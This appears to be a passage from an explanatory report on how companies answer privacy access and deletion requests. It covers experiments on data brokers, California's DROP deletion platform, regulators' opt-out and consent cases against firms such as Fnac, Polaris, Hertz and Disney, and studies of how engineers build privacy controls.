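A data subject can ask a company what data it holds about them, and researchers use this right to run experiments. They send the same request to many organisations and record which ones reply, what proof of identity each asks for and what it sends back.

### Answering one request

Suppose Ana asks the fictional shop for a copy of her data, and then asks it to erase everything it does not have to keep. The shop has to do five things.

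1. *Verify the sender.* If Ana sends the request from inside the app, her password is reasonable proof. If it comes from an unknown email address, the GDPR lets the shop ask for more information, but only if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing.
2. *Find her records.* Orders carry Ana's customer number, support messages carry her email address, and clicks from before she opened an account carry only her phone's advertising identifier. If the shop misses a connection, the reply is incomplete. If it makes a wrong one, Ana receives the clicks of whoever owned the phone before her. A database built to find one person's rows helps only with the data stored in it.
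3. *Leave out other people's data.* Her gift order contains a friend's name and address, and the right to a copy may not harm the rights of others.
4. *Pass the request on.* The shop has to instruct its processors, such as the firm that sends its newsletters. It must also tell other recipients about an erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
5. *Prove completion.* Each system reports what it deleted, and the shop repeats the search. It also keeps a little data about Ana on purpose. If it buys marketing lists, it needs a suppression list of people who asked for deletion, or the next purchase will bring her back.

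If a model contains her data, the shop may have to retrain it as well.

Some large companies receive fewer than 100 access requests a year, according to an interview study that Birrell and colleagues summarise, and at some only four or five people have the access needed to answer them. Staff can handle that many by hand, but data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, may need software. Brokers registered in California reported 58 million deletion requests, 99 million opt-outs and 4 million access requests for 2024, according to *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026). The load is very uneven. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that about a quarter of the registered firms had received no deletion requests from Californians in their latest reporting period.

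### Requests from impostors

The shop causes a data breach if it sends Ana's data to someone pretending to be her, but demanding too much proof of identity denies her the right of access. Several teams have tested companies' identity checks by sending false requests, and Birrell and colleagues collect the results. Of 334 popular websites, 58 took no steps to verify the sender. Researchers who used publicly available information to impersonate someone obtained personal data from 10 of 14 organisations in one experiment, 15 of 55 in another and 60 of 150 in a third. The samples are too different to average, but even the lowest rate is above a quarter. Years later, the same attack still worked on around half of the vulnerable organisations.

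Companies often ask for an identity card, though estimates of how many do so range from 10% to 71%. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) points out that attackers can forge official documents, and that a corrupt government could do so to spy on dissidents through the services they use. It proposes confirming requests through a second channel that the person and the company have agreed on, such as a phone number. Ana's shop could easily do this, but a broker she has never dealt with could not.

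### What the replies leave out

Birrell and colleagues report that between about a quarter and nearly half of websites missed the GDPR's one-month deadline, depending on the study. For apps the figure was 19–28%, and in one experiment a reminder lowered it to 20%, so some of the failures were probably due to neglect rather than refusal.

Replies that arrive on time are often incomplete. In one user study, 82% of people wanted to see data the company had derived about them, such as the share of Ana's visits that went to running shoes, but only 39% of replies included any. Similarly, 81% wanted to see data the company had acquired from third parties, but only 49% of replies included any.

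To check a reply, researchers need to know what data the company received. They can record an app's traffic and then ask the developer for the data. In a 2014 test, only 43% of apps and websites returned data that matched what the researchers had observed. In 2023 Samarin and colleagues sent requests to 109 Android developers, and van Kempen and colleagues call the under-reporting found in that study "alarming". A missing value doesn't prove concealment, since the developer may not have kept it.

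*GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) reports that the same company could return different amounts of data depending on whether the researchers invoked the right of access or the right to data portability. Some of that difference is lawful, since portability covers only data the person provided. Some companies in the same tests verified identity very well and then sent the data unprotected.

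### Testing the data brokers

*Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of every registered data broker in California. The researchers removed duplicates and other unusable entries from a list of 543 and sent access requests to the remaining 454. One researcher, a California resident, made all the requests under their own name over about seven months. Of the brokers contacted, 43% never answered.

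Their comparison with earlier tests includes these response rates:

| Who received the requests | Year | Number | Share that replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, asked for portable data | 2018 | 229 | 75% |
| Tracking services | 2018 | 36 | 58% |
| Common websites | 2019 | 55 | 93% |
| Common websites | 2020 | 317 | 71% |
| Smartphone apps | 2023 | 109 | 81% |
| People-search websites | 2024 | 20 | 82–100% |
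| All registered Californian brokers | 2024–2025 | 454 | 57% |

The low rate in the last row does not hold for all brokers, since people-search websites are brokers too. Any reply counts here, including a refusal.

Most of the brokers that replied had no data about the researcher, who had to give each of them personal details to find this out. California's rules require a business to match at least two details against its records before it lists the categories of data it holds about a person, and at least three, plus a signed declaration, before it hands over the data itself. A broker with no record of the person has nothing to match these details against. The law forbids brokers to use the details for anything else, but the person who sent them cannot check whether the brokers comply.

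The researchers chose access requests because they did not trust the answers to deletion requests. A broker could promise to delete any data it found but never look for it, and would not have to prove anything.

In *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen and colleagues tested requests to delete data and to opt out of its sale. From October to December 2025, they wrote to all registered data brokers in the names of two invented people, one for each kind of request. Response rates ranged from 30% to 86%. Most brokers seemed to comply, but some demanded proof of identity for an opt-out, which Californian rules forbid. The last answers to opt-outs came after about 100 days, although brokers have 15 business days to stop selling the data.

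Invented names kept the brokers from looking up the researchers and guessing that this was a test, but they also meant the brokers had nothing to delete. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about forms, delays and unlawful demands, but none about whether brokers erase real records. Researchers testing an app can first create an account for an invented person and fill it with data, but this is much harder with a broker, which has no accounts for the public.

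People can pay a company to send such requests for them. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a test of ten of these removal services, none of which was fully effective.

### Data that nobody can find for its subject

Data protection by design can work against these rights. Suppose the shop replaces customer numbers in its old click history with random codes and destroys the list that connects them. Its analysts can no longer look Ana up, which protects her, but the shop also cannot find her clicks when she asks to see or erase them. She loses those rights even though some risk remains. If the history is detailed enough, someone who knows three or four things she bought, and when, could still pick out her code and read the rest.

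The GDPR partly allows this outcome. Under Article 11, a controller does not have to keep identifying information just to answer requests. If it can show that it cannot identify the person, the rights of access and erasure do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

Experiments show how hard it can be to supply that information. For *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018), researchers asked tracking companies for the data attached to a cookie and included the identifier each company had stored in their browser. Including it is sensible because the company files its data under that identifier, but few people would know how to extract one. In another test, researchers offered only an IP address as proof, and every company refused, which is defensible because several people can share an IP address.

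One response to the conflict is to make such proof easier to give. Birrell and colleagues describe VICEROY, a browser extension that lets people without an account make requests a company can verify. Another response is to keep the list of codes under separate control and use it only to answer requests. The shop could then find Ana, but so could a thief who stole both the list and the click history.

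Defenders of removing identifiers can argue that a breach threatens every customer, while few customers ever ask for their data. This argument is strong when the remaining data is close to anonymous, but weak when it includes a long click history. An outsider could identify a person from such a history, so the company should have to explain why it cannot.

### California's deletion platform

In January 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), through which a resident can send one deletion request to every registered data broker. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August. The state checks that the person lives in California, and brokers may not contact them for further proof. Residents therefore don't have to give new data to hundreds of companies, which was the worst feature of the broker experiments.

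The platform matches people by hashing, which turns a piece of text into a code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Suppose María O'Neill-Cruz, born on 3 July 1988, lives in ZIP code 94110-2304. CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, the text of the rules, prescribes lower case, no accents or punctuation, and a five-digit ZIP code. With *h* for the hash and + for joining codes together, her entry is

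```
h( h("maria") + h("oneillcruz") + h("19880703") + h("94110") )
```

A broker downloads a list of such codes at least every 45 days, computes codes from its own records in the same way and looks for matches. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* describes six lists. One uses name, birth date and ZIP code, as above. The others use email address, phone number, a phone's advertising identifier, the identifier of an internet-connected television, or name plus vehicle number. Brokers must use every list that fits their data, unless two lists would find exactly the same people.

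| What the broker finds | What it must do | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| One person with this identifier | Delete their data, including inferences, unless exempt | Record deleted |
| Several people with this identifier | Stop selling or sharing the data of all of them | Record opted out of sale |
| A person whose data is all exempt | Nothing | Record exempted |
| No match | Check new data against the list before selling it | Record not found |

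If María shares a phone number with her husband, a broker that matches records by phone number will keep both their records but stop selling them, although he made no request.

An earlier draft set a 50% threshold for matching identifiers. According to JD Supra's *What the CPPA Has to Say About the Delete Act*, the agency raised it to 100% to avoid deleting the wrong people's data. As a result, a broker with María's previous ZIP code will not find her through the first list unless she has entered that ZIP code too. The law firm Kelley Drye expects "no match" to be common among brokers that file data under their own advertising identifiers. Rosemblat and Andrusov (2026) told the agency's board in *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* that by mid-July only a third of requests included an identifier for a phone, television or car. Brokers that identify people only by their devices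 could not match the other two-thirds.

Hashing also hides less than it seems to. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and each broker receives the hashing method, so a broker could hash them all within hours and match the results against the list to recover the phone numbers. The protection comes mainly from the rules, which forbid brokers to use the lists for anything but compliance.

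White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests within a week of the August deadline. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) states that 99% of them had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. Smalley (2026) reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that in late November the agency's departing director, Tom Kemp, put the average at more than 200 deletions per user, for over 600,000 users.

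Such large numbers in four months suggest that many brokers had records to match. But Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a blog series by the maker of a privacy app, notes that the brokers report the deletions themselves. Tobin wants the agency to publish the totals for all four answers, which would show how often brokers find no match.

A broker can accurately report "record deleted" and still hold some of the person's data. Brokers may keep public records and anything the person gave them directly as a customer, and they may leave data in backups until they restore or use them. They may also remove identifiers instead of erasing a record, which leaves María no practical way to check what remains.

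The platform does not cover ordinary businesses like Ana's shop. California's general deletion right has let such businesses keep data they obtained from third parties. A law signed in September ends that exception from January 2027 and allows suppression lists, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

Journalists have started a more direct test of the platform. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to request their data from some of the largest brokers, and to repeat the request after the deadline. A broker that sends the same full profile both times has not deleted it. If the second reply is empty, the broker may have erased the data or only left it out of the reply. An auditor with access to the broker's systems could tell the difference, and California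 will require independent audits of brokers every three years from 2028.

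## Regulators' cases and incident reports

Crawlers and test requests can show that a company ignored someone's choice, but seldom why. Regulators can demand documents and make a company explain what its software was doing, so their decisions sometimes identify the step at which the choice stopped having any effect.

### Fnac's recommendation tracker

The case that most resembles the invented shop involves Fnac, a French chain that sells books and electronics. About 37,400 people a day used its app, which recorded the products they looked at, both to recommend other products and to train the recommendation algorithm. On 22 October 2026 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined two companies in the group a total of €7 million for doing this without consent. The case began in September 2023 with a complaint from noyb, which also complained about a property app and a fitness app.

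Rijo (2026), in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*, describes the inspection. In March 2024, the CNIL's inspectors opened the app as a new user would. According to the consent banner, some trackers were needed "to provide you with the best possible recommendations" and would run even if the user clicked "Continue without accepting". The inspectors clicked it, recorded the traffic and found that the app kept sending requests to another company's domain. According to the CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, the requests contained an identifier that Fnac had assigned to the user and information such as the products the user had viewed.

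Fnac never disputed this. It argued that it had not needed consent. Article 82 of the French Data Protection Act, which contains the country's cookie rules, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device. It has two exemptions:

- the tracker serves only to enable or facilitate electronic communication
- the tracker is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has expressly requested

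Fnac relied on the second. The campaign group P·U·R·R attended the hearing on 1 October and summarised the arguments in *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026). Fnac said that nobody installs its app by accident. It argued that people who install the app, open it and accept the terms expect the same experience as in a Fnac shop, and so in effect ask for recommendations. Fnac compared basic personalisation to arranging the shelves.

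The rapporteur, who presents the case against the company, replied that arranging shelves requires no personal data. If someone searches for a phone, the app can suggest a charger based on the product on the screen. Recommendations based on earlier purchases require personal data, but they are a different service, and Fnac itself treated them as a separate level of personalisation.

This reply is strong because it tests "strictly necessary" against what the software needs. An engineer could build the charger suggestion from a table of matching products and leave the user's identifier out of the request. The sanctions committee refused the exemption for everything Fnac did with the tracker, including training. Training is the hardest use to defend on Fnac's argument, because a customer looking for a phone has not requested improvements to an algorithm.

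Ana's choice would have been lost at collection, the first of the six stages, even though no program malfunctioned. Fnac had classified the tracker as exempt and stated this in its banner. It told the committee that its data protection officer, its lawyers and a former CNIL employee had studied the matter. If Fnac had run an enforcer like the one from ETH Zürich and used Fnac's own reading of the law as the policy, the enforcer would have let every request through.

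Fnac also argued that the rules on trackers were unsettled. The CNIL disagreed, and held against the company the "consistent and well-established body of case law" on trackers for personalisation and commercial targeting. Fnac also said that adding consent had been technically difficult because mobile apps have no cookies, and that it had originally wanted to spare users another banner. The committee answered that Fnac's revenue had grown even though the company withdrew the tool at the end of 2024. That is weak evidence about the tool's value, because a retailer's revenue depends on many other factors.

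The rapporteur had proposed a fine of €10 million and no order, because the violation had ended. The committee set a lower fine but did not accept that replacing the tool had solved the problem. It ordered the companies to demonstrate, within a month of receiving the decision, that the new tool obtains consent wherever the law requires it, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay.

Fnac can easily produce part of that evidence by repeating the inspectors' test on a newly installed app. It can refuse consent and check that no request carries a user identifier to the recommendation service, then accept, withdraw consent and check again. This test would not detect data that Fnac's own servers pass on, so a convincing demonstration would also include the server logs.

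Article 82 concerns access to the phone, so the CNIL punished Fnac for how it obtained the data, and it announced no order to delete the algorithm trained on it. For the same reason, a new EU rule allowing companies to train models on the basis of legitimate interests would not by itself have made Fnac's tracker lawful.

### "Decline All"

California regulators have mostly pursued companies whose opt-outs did not work. Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles and snowmobiles, had a "Your Privacy Choices" link on its website that opened a panel telling visitors to click "Decline All" to opt out of targeted advertising. In 2026, investigators from the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, clicked the button and found that the click triggered a Meta tracking pixel, which shared personal information.

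De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, concludes that companies have to test the exact moment of the click, since a test that starts after the panel closes can miss the disclosure. One way such a fault can arise is through a tag manager, a program that loads a site's trackers according to rules. If one rule says "load the pixel on any click", this invented sequence can follow:

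```
10:00:00.000   visitor clicks "Decline All"
10:00:00.020   tag manager applies the rule "any click" and loads the pixel
10:00:00.150   panel stores the refusal
```

The consent record would be correct, and every page the visitor opened afterwards might respect it.

De La Torre describes other failures at Polaris, which happened at different points:

- *Before the company acted on the choice.* People who opted out through a web form had to answer an email first, and Polaris warned that it would cancel the request if they did not reply within ten days. The form already contained the information Polaris needed.
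- *Between the browser and the trackers.* Some trackers were configured in a way that ignored Global Privacy Control, so Polaris went on sharing data after the browser had sent an opt-out.
- *Beyond the first recipient.* Some trackers directed the browser to an advertising company for cookie matching, in which companies link the different identifiers they have given the same browser. The browser then sent personal information to further companies.

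Because of the cookie matching, CalPrivacy counted at least five violations for each affected visit, including return visits. A visitor who opted out and came back three times would account for at least 20 violations.

Polaris agreed to a fine of $910,986. For three years it must scan its trackers every quarter and check that each one is set up to pass on opt-out signals where the rules require it. An officer or director must certify compliance every year. Minnesota took part in the investigation and reached its own settlement for $150,000. *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls it the first action under the state's consumer privacy law, which took effect in mid-2025.

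Polaris admitted the description of the joint investigation but neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The evidence for the pixel is still fairly solid because the investigators observed it themselves, but the number of visitors it affected is less clear.

### Choices that stayed on one device

De La Torre reports that the panel at the car rental company Hertz could show advertising cookies as switched off before the visitor's choice had taken effect. A visitor who saw the switch at "off" might well have closed the panel, believing there was nothing left to do. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) adds that Hertz allegedly failed to process opt-out signals from browsers or explain how it handled them.

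The settlement is unusually detailed about what Hertz must test each quarter. Hertz must check that opt-outs work on different browsers and mobile platforms, and for every tag management container, which is a separate set of rules for loading trackers. It must test both the live website and the staging version, a private copy where developers try out changes. An opt-out can work on one and fail on the other if their trackers differ. Hertz must also keep an inventory of its trackers and review new ones before adding them. Its published figures on privacy requests must state how many opt-outs came from browser signals. A figure near zero would suggest that something was wrong, because many visitors' browsers send the signal automatically.

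On the same day, CalPrivacy gave Filson, a clothing retailer, 30 days to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies. Filson may resume only once it can certify that it complies, whereas Fnac may use its new tool while it gathers the evidence.

In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million in a settlement with California's attorney general over opt-outs that worked but each covered too little. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) notes that each switch in Disney's apps applied to only one streaming service or device, and that Disney honoured a browser's opt-out signal only on the device that sent it. A customer with two services on a phone, a laptop and a television might therefore have had to opt out six times. According to Data Protection Report's *Partial compliance is noncompliance* (2026), the app offered no opt-out on some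 televisions.

Disney could have avoided much of this by storing the choice under the customer's account, where it can apply wherever that customer logs in, instead of under a device identifier, which covers only one device. Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on the law: "businesses can't force people to go device-by-device or service-by-service". For someone who isn't logged in, Disney could still link the choice only to the device.

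Even an opt-out that covered the whole account would have missed some data flows. IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date* reports that other companies' pixels embedded in Disney's services could still collect data for sale. Lowenstein Sandler's *California Attorney General Secures Record CCPA Settlement* (2026) warns the firm's clients that an opt-out that only switches off a script in the browser may not affect data sent from one server to another. This problem is becoming more common as companies move data collection from the browser to their servers, but the warning is general and not a finding about Disney. Disney must report to the attorney general every 60 days until all its services comply.

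### Relying on a vendor

Most companies buy their consent tools. In May 2025, in its case against the menswear retailer Todd Snyder, CalPrivacy held that a company is still responsible for whether such a tool works. For 40 days, visitors who tried to opt out through Todd Snyder's cookie panel saw it disappear before they could make a choice. The agency said that the company would have noticed the problem if it had been monitoring its website, but it had relied on a vendor's privacy tool without checking that the tool worked. Todd Snyder also demanded more information than it needed from people who made privacy requests. InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* lists the settlement at $345,178.

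An ordinary error monitor might have missed this failure because the panel still loaded and sent no entries to the opt-out database, so there were no faulty ones to detect. A daily count of opt-outs would have caught it, since a sudden fall to zero is easy to see on a busy site. An automated test that clicked through the panel every night would also have caught it.

Healthline, which publishes health articles, gave readers several ways to opt out, but California's attorney general alleged that these failed to stop targeted advertising. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.55 million. According to the complaint, Healthline had also assumed, without checking, that one of its advertising partners had signed an industry agreement on handling the data of people who opt out.

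### Data used for the wrong purpose

The Healthline complaint also made an allegation that a working opt-out would not have resolved. The company had sent advertisers the titles of articles that people were reading. Some titles were addressed to people newly diagnosed with a disease, such as multiple sclerosis, and so suggested that the reader had it. The attorney general argued that this broke the purpose limitation rule in California's privacy law because readers would not expect Healthline to use their data this way. The settlement bars Healthline from sharing titles that reveal a probable diagnosis.

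Under this reading, a company in an opt-out state can break the law even when the people whose data it uses never opted out. The California Attorney General's Office has since cited purpose limitation in announcing an investigation of companies that use personal data to set individual prices (*Privacy & Identity Theft*, 2026).

The titles would also be hard for software to catch. A tool that labels columns by their names, as Microsoft's Grok did, would probably treat a column called `page_title` as harmless. Whether the column holds health data depends on each title and on who is reading, because a medical student may open the same article as a patient.

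From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and more than 140 million people supplied them. Twitter also used these details for advertising. Advertisers could upload lists of their own customers' phone numbers and email addresses, and Twitter matched them against the details its users had given, including those given for security, so that the advertisers could reach those customers.

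Twitter disclosed this in October 2019 and called it an error. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle a complaint the US government had brought on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint alleged that Twitter deceived people by telling them about the security purpose but not the advertising. Twitter confirmed the basic facts in its statement, but no court tested whether it was an accident.

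Facebook had done much the same with the phone numbers its users gave for security. At both companies, the advertising program could read a number with no indication of why the person had supplied it. To prevent this, the companies would have had to store the purpose with each number, as the Hippocratic database does with Bob's two numbers.

### Objections that never left the doctor's surgery

Patients in England could tell their family doctor that they did not want their confidential health records used for purposes beyond their own care, such as research. The choice then had to pass through four steps.

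1. The patient told the surgery.
2. The surgery entered a code in the patient's record.
3. The surgery's software sent the objection to NHS Digital, the national body that held the health service's data.
4. NHS Digital removed the patient's data before it supplied records to researchers and auditors.

In July 2018 a health minister told Parliament that 150,000 patients' objections to sharing their data had never reached NHS Digital. A coding error by the software company TPP had affected objections recorded since March 2015 in surgeries that used its system. The patients' data was therefore used in research and clinical audits until NHS Digital corrected the fault in June 2018.

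NHS Digital's filter correctly applied the list of objections it had. Like any opt-out system, it treated a missing record as permission, so it couldn't distinguish a patient who had not objected from one whose objection TPP's software had failed to send.

Comparing the number of objections each surgery had recorded with the number NHS Digital had received could have revealed the fault earlier. By the time the error was discovered, the health service had introduced a national opt-out that patients can set directly. Their choice no longer passes through the surgery's software, so this particular error cannot recur.

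### When a court forbids deletion

OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered the company to preserve and separate all output data that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required the deletion. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order did not cover Enterprise customers or customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data.

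The legal duty to preserve evidence overrode the duty to delete data, without any software failure. Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI objected that the preservation order conflicted with its promises to users. The publishers' best argument was that deletion is irreversible, so relevant conversations might be gone before the court could identify them.

The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that the judge approved in October. OpenAI resumed its usual deletion schedule but had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. The end of the order therefore changed little at first for people who had deleted a chat during those months.

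European law only partly resolves such conflicts. Article 17 of the GDPR exempts data from erasure if it is necessary for legal claims, which may cover some of these conversations. But a legal obligation counts as a basis for processing under Article 6 only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an order from an American court isn't enough by itself.

A deletion system must be able to handle such an order, known as a legal hold. The earlier erasure rule for the invented shop cannot, because it checks for exemptions only when the request is made. Suppose a court imposes a hold on 13 May and lifts it on 26 September.

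| Ana asks for erasure | What the earlier rule does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, before the hold | Forces erasure by 3 June, in breach of the court's order | The shop waits, then erases after 26 September |
| 20 May, during the hold | Treats the data as exempt and never erases it | The shop waits, then erases after 26 September |

Two rules together give the right result:

```
hold(d)  IMPLIES  NOT erase(p, d)

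request_erasure(p, d) at least 30 days ago  AND  no hold(d) in the last 30 days
  IMPLIES  erase(p, d) has happened since the request
```

The first prevents deletion during the hold. The second gives the shop 30 days without a hold to carry out the request, so Ana's data would be deleted by 26 October in both cases. The shop also has to block every other use of the data in the meantime. Otherwise it could keep training models on clicks that Ana has asked it to erase, even though the hold is meant to preserve evidence.

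### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by where the rule was lost. Some companies appear more than once because they had several failures.

| Type of failure | Case | Where the rule was lost | How the facts became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice not recorded | Todd Snyder | The cookie panel disappeared before people could choose | Settlement |
| Choice not recorded | Polaris | The company held back opt-outs until people answered an email | Settlement |
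| Signal not passed on | Polaris, Hertz | The browser's opt-out did not stop the trackers | Settlements |
| Signal not passed on | Disney | The choice stayed on one device or service | Settlement |
| Signal not passed on | Healthline | Opt-outs did not stop targeted advertising | Settlement |
| Signal not passed on | English patients | Surgery software did not send objections | Report by the supplier |
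| Flow outside the control | Fnac | The company exempted a tracker from the consent banner | Inspection and contested hearing |
| Flow outside the control | Polaris | The click on "Decline All" set off a pixel | Investigators' own test, then settlement |
| Flow outside the control | Disney | Embedded pixels kept collecting data | Settlement |
| Wrong purpose | Twitter | Advertising programs used security details | Company's disclosure, then settlement |
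| Wrong purpose | Healthline | Advertisers received titles that suggested a diagnosis | Settlement |
| Conflicting duty | OpenAI | A court order suspended deletion | Public court order |

The number of rows for each type is a poor measure of how common that failure is, because authorities choose their cases, often after a complaint or because the failure is easy to see. The Fnac case started with a complaint, while Disney's came out of a wider investigation of streaming services. CalPrivacy employs technologists who test websites and apps much as academic researchers do. Nikita Samarin, one of those who worked on the Hertz case, had earlier led the study that sent access requests to 109 Android developers. These tests find broken consent banners and stray tracking pixels far more easily than they find a training job that reads the wrong table.

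Settlements also leave many facts untested. *California fines Hertz $1.5 million for breaking state data privacy law* (Smalley, 2026) describes the findings as allegations, even though Hertz agreed to the fine. A company may settle because a dispute would cost more than the penalty, and an authority that settles does not have to prove how the failure arose. The evidence on Fnac is firmer because the company contested the case but did not dispute what its app had sent.

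The size of a fine is also a poor measure of how serious a failure was. Filson paid only $217,987 because it convinced CalPrivacy that it could not afford a fine of several million.

The two clearest failures deep inside company systems, at TPP and Twitter, became known because the companies reported them. Patients had no practical way to discover that their objections had never left the surgery, and Twitter users who saw an advertisement could not tell which phone number had led to it. Similar failures in data warehouses and training jobs are therefore probably more common than these cases suggest.

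## Interviews and surveys of the people who build the controls

Regulators' cases can show at which step software lost a person's choice, but they rarely show why engineers built it that way. Researchers have asked engineers about their work, or given them a design task and examined the results.

### From principles to design strategies

*Resistance Technologies* (2025) criticises one of Cavoukian's principles, "Privacy Embedded into Design", for conveying that privacy matters without specifying what to implement. Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz had made a similar criticism by 2011. In *Engineering Privacy by Design*, a talk the Oxford Internet Institute recorded that November, Diaz argued that the principles "remain vague" and that engineers should start with data minimisation.

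Diaz gave two examples. In an electronic petition, the system can hide who signed and still reveal their votes. A road toll operator has to know whom to bill, so the system hides where each person drove. Troncoso notes in slides on the IMDEA Software Institute's website that the operator needs only the amount due. A computer in the car could calculate this amount, but the operator would then have to check it without seeing the trips. Engineers who don't know the relevant cryptography might conclude that the operator has to collect everyone's location.

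Minimisation led to a different design in each system, so Diaz warned against reducing the method to checklists that companies can complete for compliance while the risks remain. The examples are good evidence that the work takes expertise, but they help less with the invented shop, where recommendations depend on the click history itself and someone has to decide how much of it is enough.

Legal scholars have made similar complaints about Article 25. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* argues that the article fails to communicate clearly with the people who engineer information systems. *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it* adds that it names few measures other than pseudonymisation.

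*Privacy Design Strategies* (Hoepman, 2012) derives eight strategies from data protection law. They are meant to be more specific than principles but less specific than technologies, for use at the start of a project, before anyone has chosen a technology. The right-hand column applies them to the shop.

| Strategy | What it requires | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | Stop logging product views for customers who refuse both recommendations and training |
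| Hide | Keep data and the links between data out of plain view | Encrypt the order history |
| Separate | Process data in separate compartments | Keep delivery addresses and clicks in databases that are hard to link |
| Aggregate | Use the least detail that is still useful | Store weekly counts for each product category instead of single clicks |
| Inform | Tell people about the processing | Explain on the home screen that earlier visits affect the ranking |
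| Control | Give people a say over the processing | Offer separate switches for recommendations and training |
| Enforce | Have a lawful privacy policy and make sure it is followed | Block training jobs that read clicks without consent |
| Demonstrate | Be able to prove compliance | Record the result of each consent check |

An engineer then moves from a strategy to a design pattern, which is a general solution to a recurring problem, and finally to a technology. For example, one pattern for the "hide" strategy is a credential that lets people prove a fact, such as being over 18, without giving their name. Idemix is one technology that implements this pattern.

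In a later booklet on Radboud University's website, Hoepman writes that the strategies "translate vague legal norms in concrete design requirements". This is a fair description of "separate", which would have discouraged Twitter from letting its advertising programs read phone numbers given for security, but it overstates how much the strategies help with purpose limitation. In Hoepman's mapping, only "enforce" covers most of that principle, and it requires engineers to follow a lawful policy but gives no guidance on writing one. Hoepman acknowledges that purpose limitation also needs procedures and organisational measures. The 2012 paper found many design patterns for "minimise" and "hide" but none for "separate" or "control".

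### Who feels responsible

Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019) interviewed four senior engineers and two heads of academic software groups for seven and a half hours in total. They classed 188 of the 243 remarks about privacy as negative, sceptical or pessimistic. Interviewees who said more count for more in this tally. One person, for example, made six remarks that privacy work was inconvenient.

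Two of the six engineers Bednar and colleagues interviewed said they were responsible for privacy in their systems, but denied it elsewhere in the same interview. Five of the six considered privacy a legal issue that had to be settled before engineers could do much, although the EU had had a data protection directive since 1995. Some found working with lawyers tiring, and one described explaining certain things to a company lawyer as "a nightmare". Bednar and colleagues note that legal scholars are just as frustrated with engineers, but they didn't interview the lawyers these engineers had worked with.

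The researchers compared the interviews with an online survey of 124 engineers recruited through the same technology conference's mailing list. About two thirds said they could build in privacy mechanisms if they wanted to, and 63% felt responsible for doing so. But 52% said they lacked the autonomy, and only 22% said that time was not a problem. Thirty-eight percent worked for organisations with no clear expectation about privacy or a negative one.

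By their own account, these engineers mostly lacked authority and time, not knowledge. Bednar and colleagues cite similar evidence from Szekely's survey of 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands, most of whom said they would carry out a privacy decision even if they disagreed with it. Senarath and Arachchilage, whose experiment is described next, cite a study by Hadar and colleagues which found that an organisation's culture and policies can encourage or discourage developers from considering privacy.

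The interviews took place before the GDPR applied, and the conference specialised in experimental technology. Engineers who maintain an ordinary company's data warehouse today may see their responsibilities differently.

### What 36 developers designed

People can misjudge their own abilities, so Senarath and Arachchilage (2018), in *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems?*, had developers design an application through which patients pay to consult doctors remotely. The instructions included a requirement for user privacy, but also a suggestion to earn money by sharing data with insurers and hospitals. Each developer described the effects on people's privacy, listed and justified the data to collect, and drew diagrams of the data flows and the database. The developers then answered a questionnaire about the difficulties they had.

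| Difficulty | Developers affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| They could not tell whether they had done it right | 14 |
| They could not connect privacy requirements with techniques | 12 |
| They thought privacy conflicted with what the system had to do | 10 |
| They did not know the established privacy practices | 7 |
| They relied on personal opinion, for instance that storing raw data was harmless | 6 |

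Three quarters of the developers said they had applied data minimisation, though some weren't sure they had done it correctly. Ten said they had carried out a privacy impact assessment, a structured analysis of how a system could harm people's privacy and what to do about it. Senarath and Arachchilage judged only two of these successful, both by developers with previous training. One developer claimed to have followed privacy by design but had left contact details unencrypted.

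These results cast doubt on the confidence that engineers expressed in Bednar and colleagues' survey, although the two studies covered different groups. A developer can believe that a design protects privacy but have no way to check. Senarath and Arachchilage recommend that privacy guidance name specific techniques and include steps for evaluating the result.

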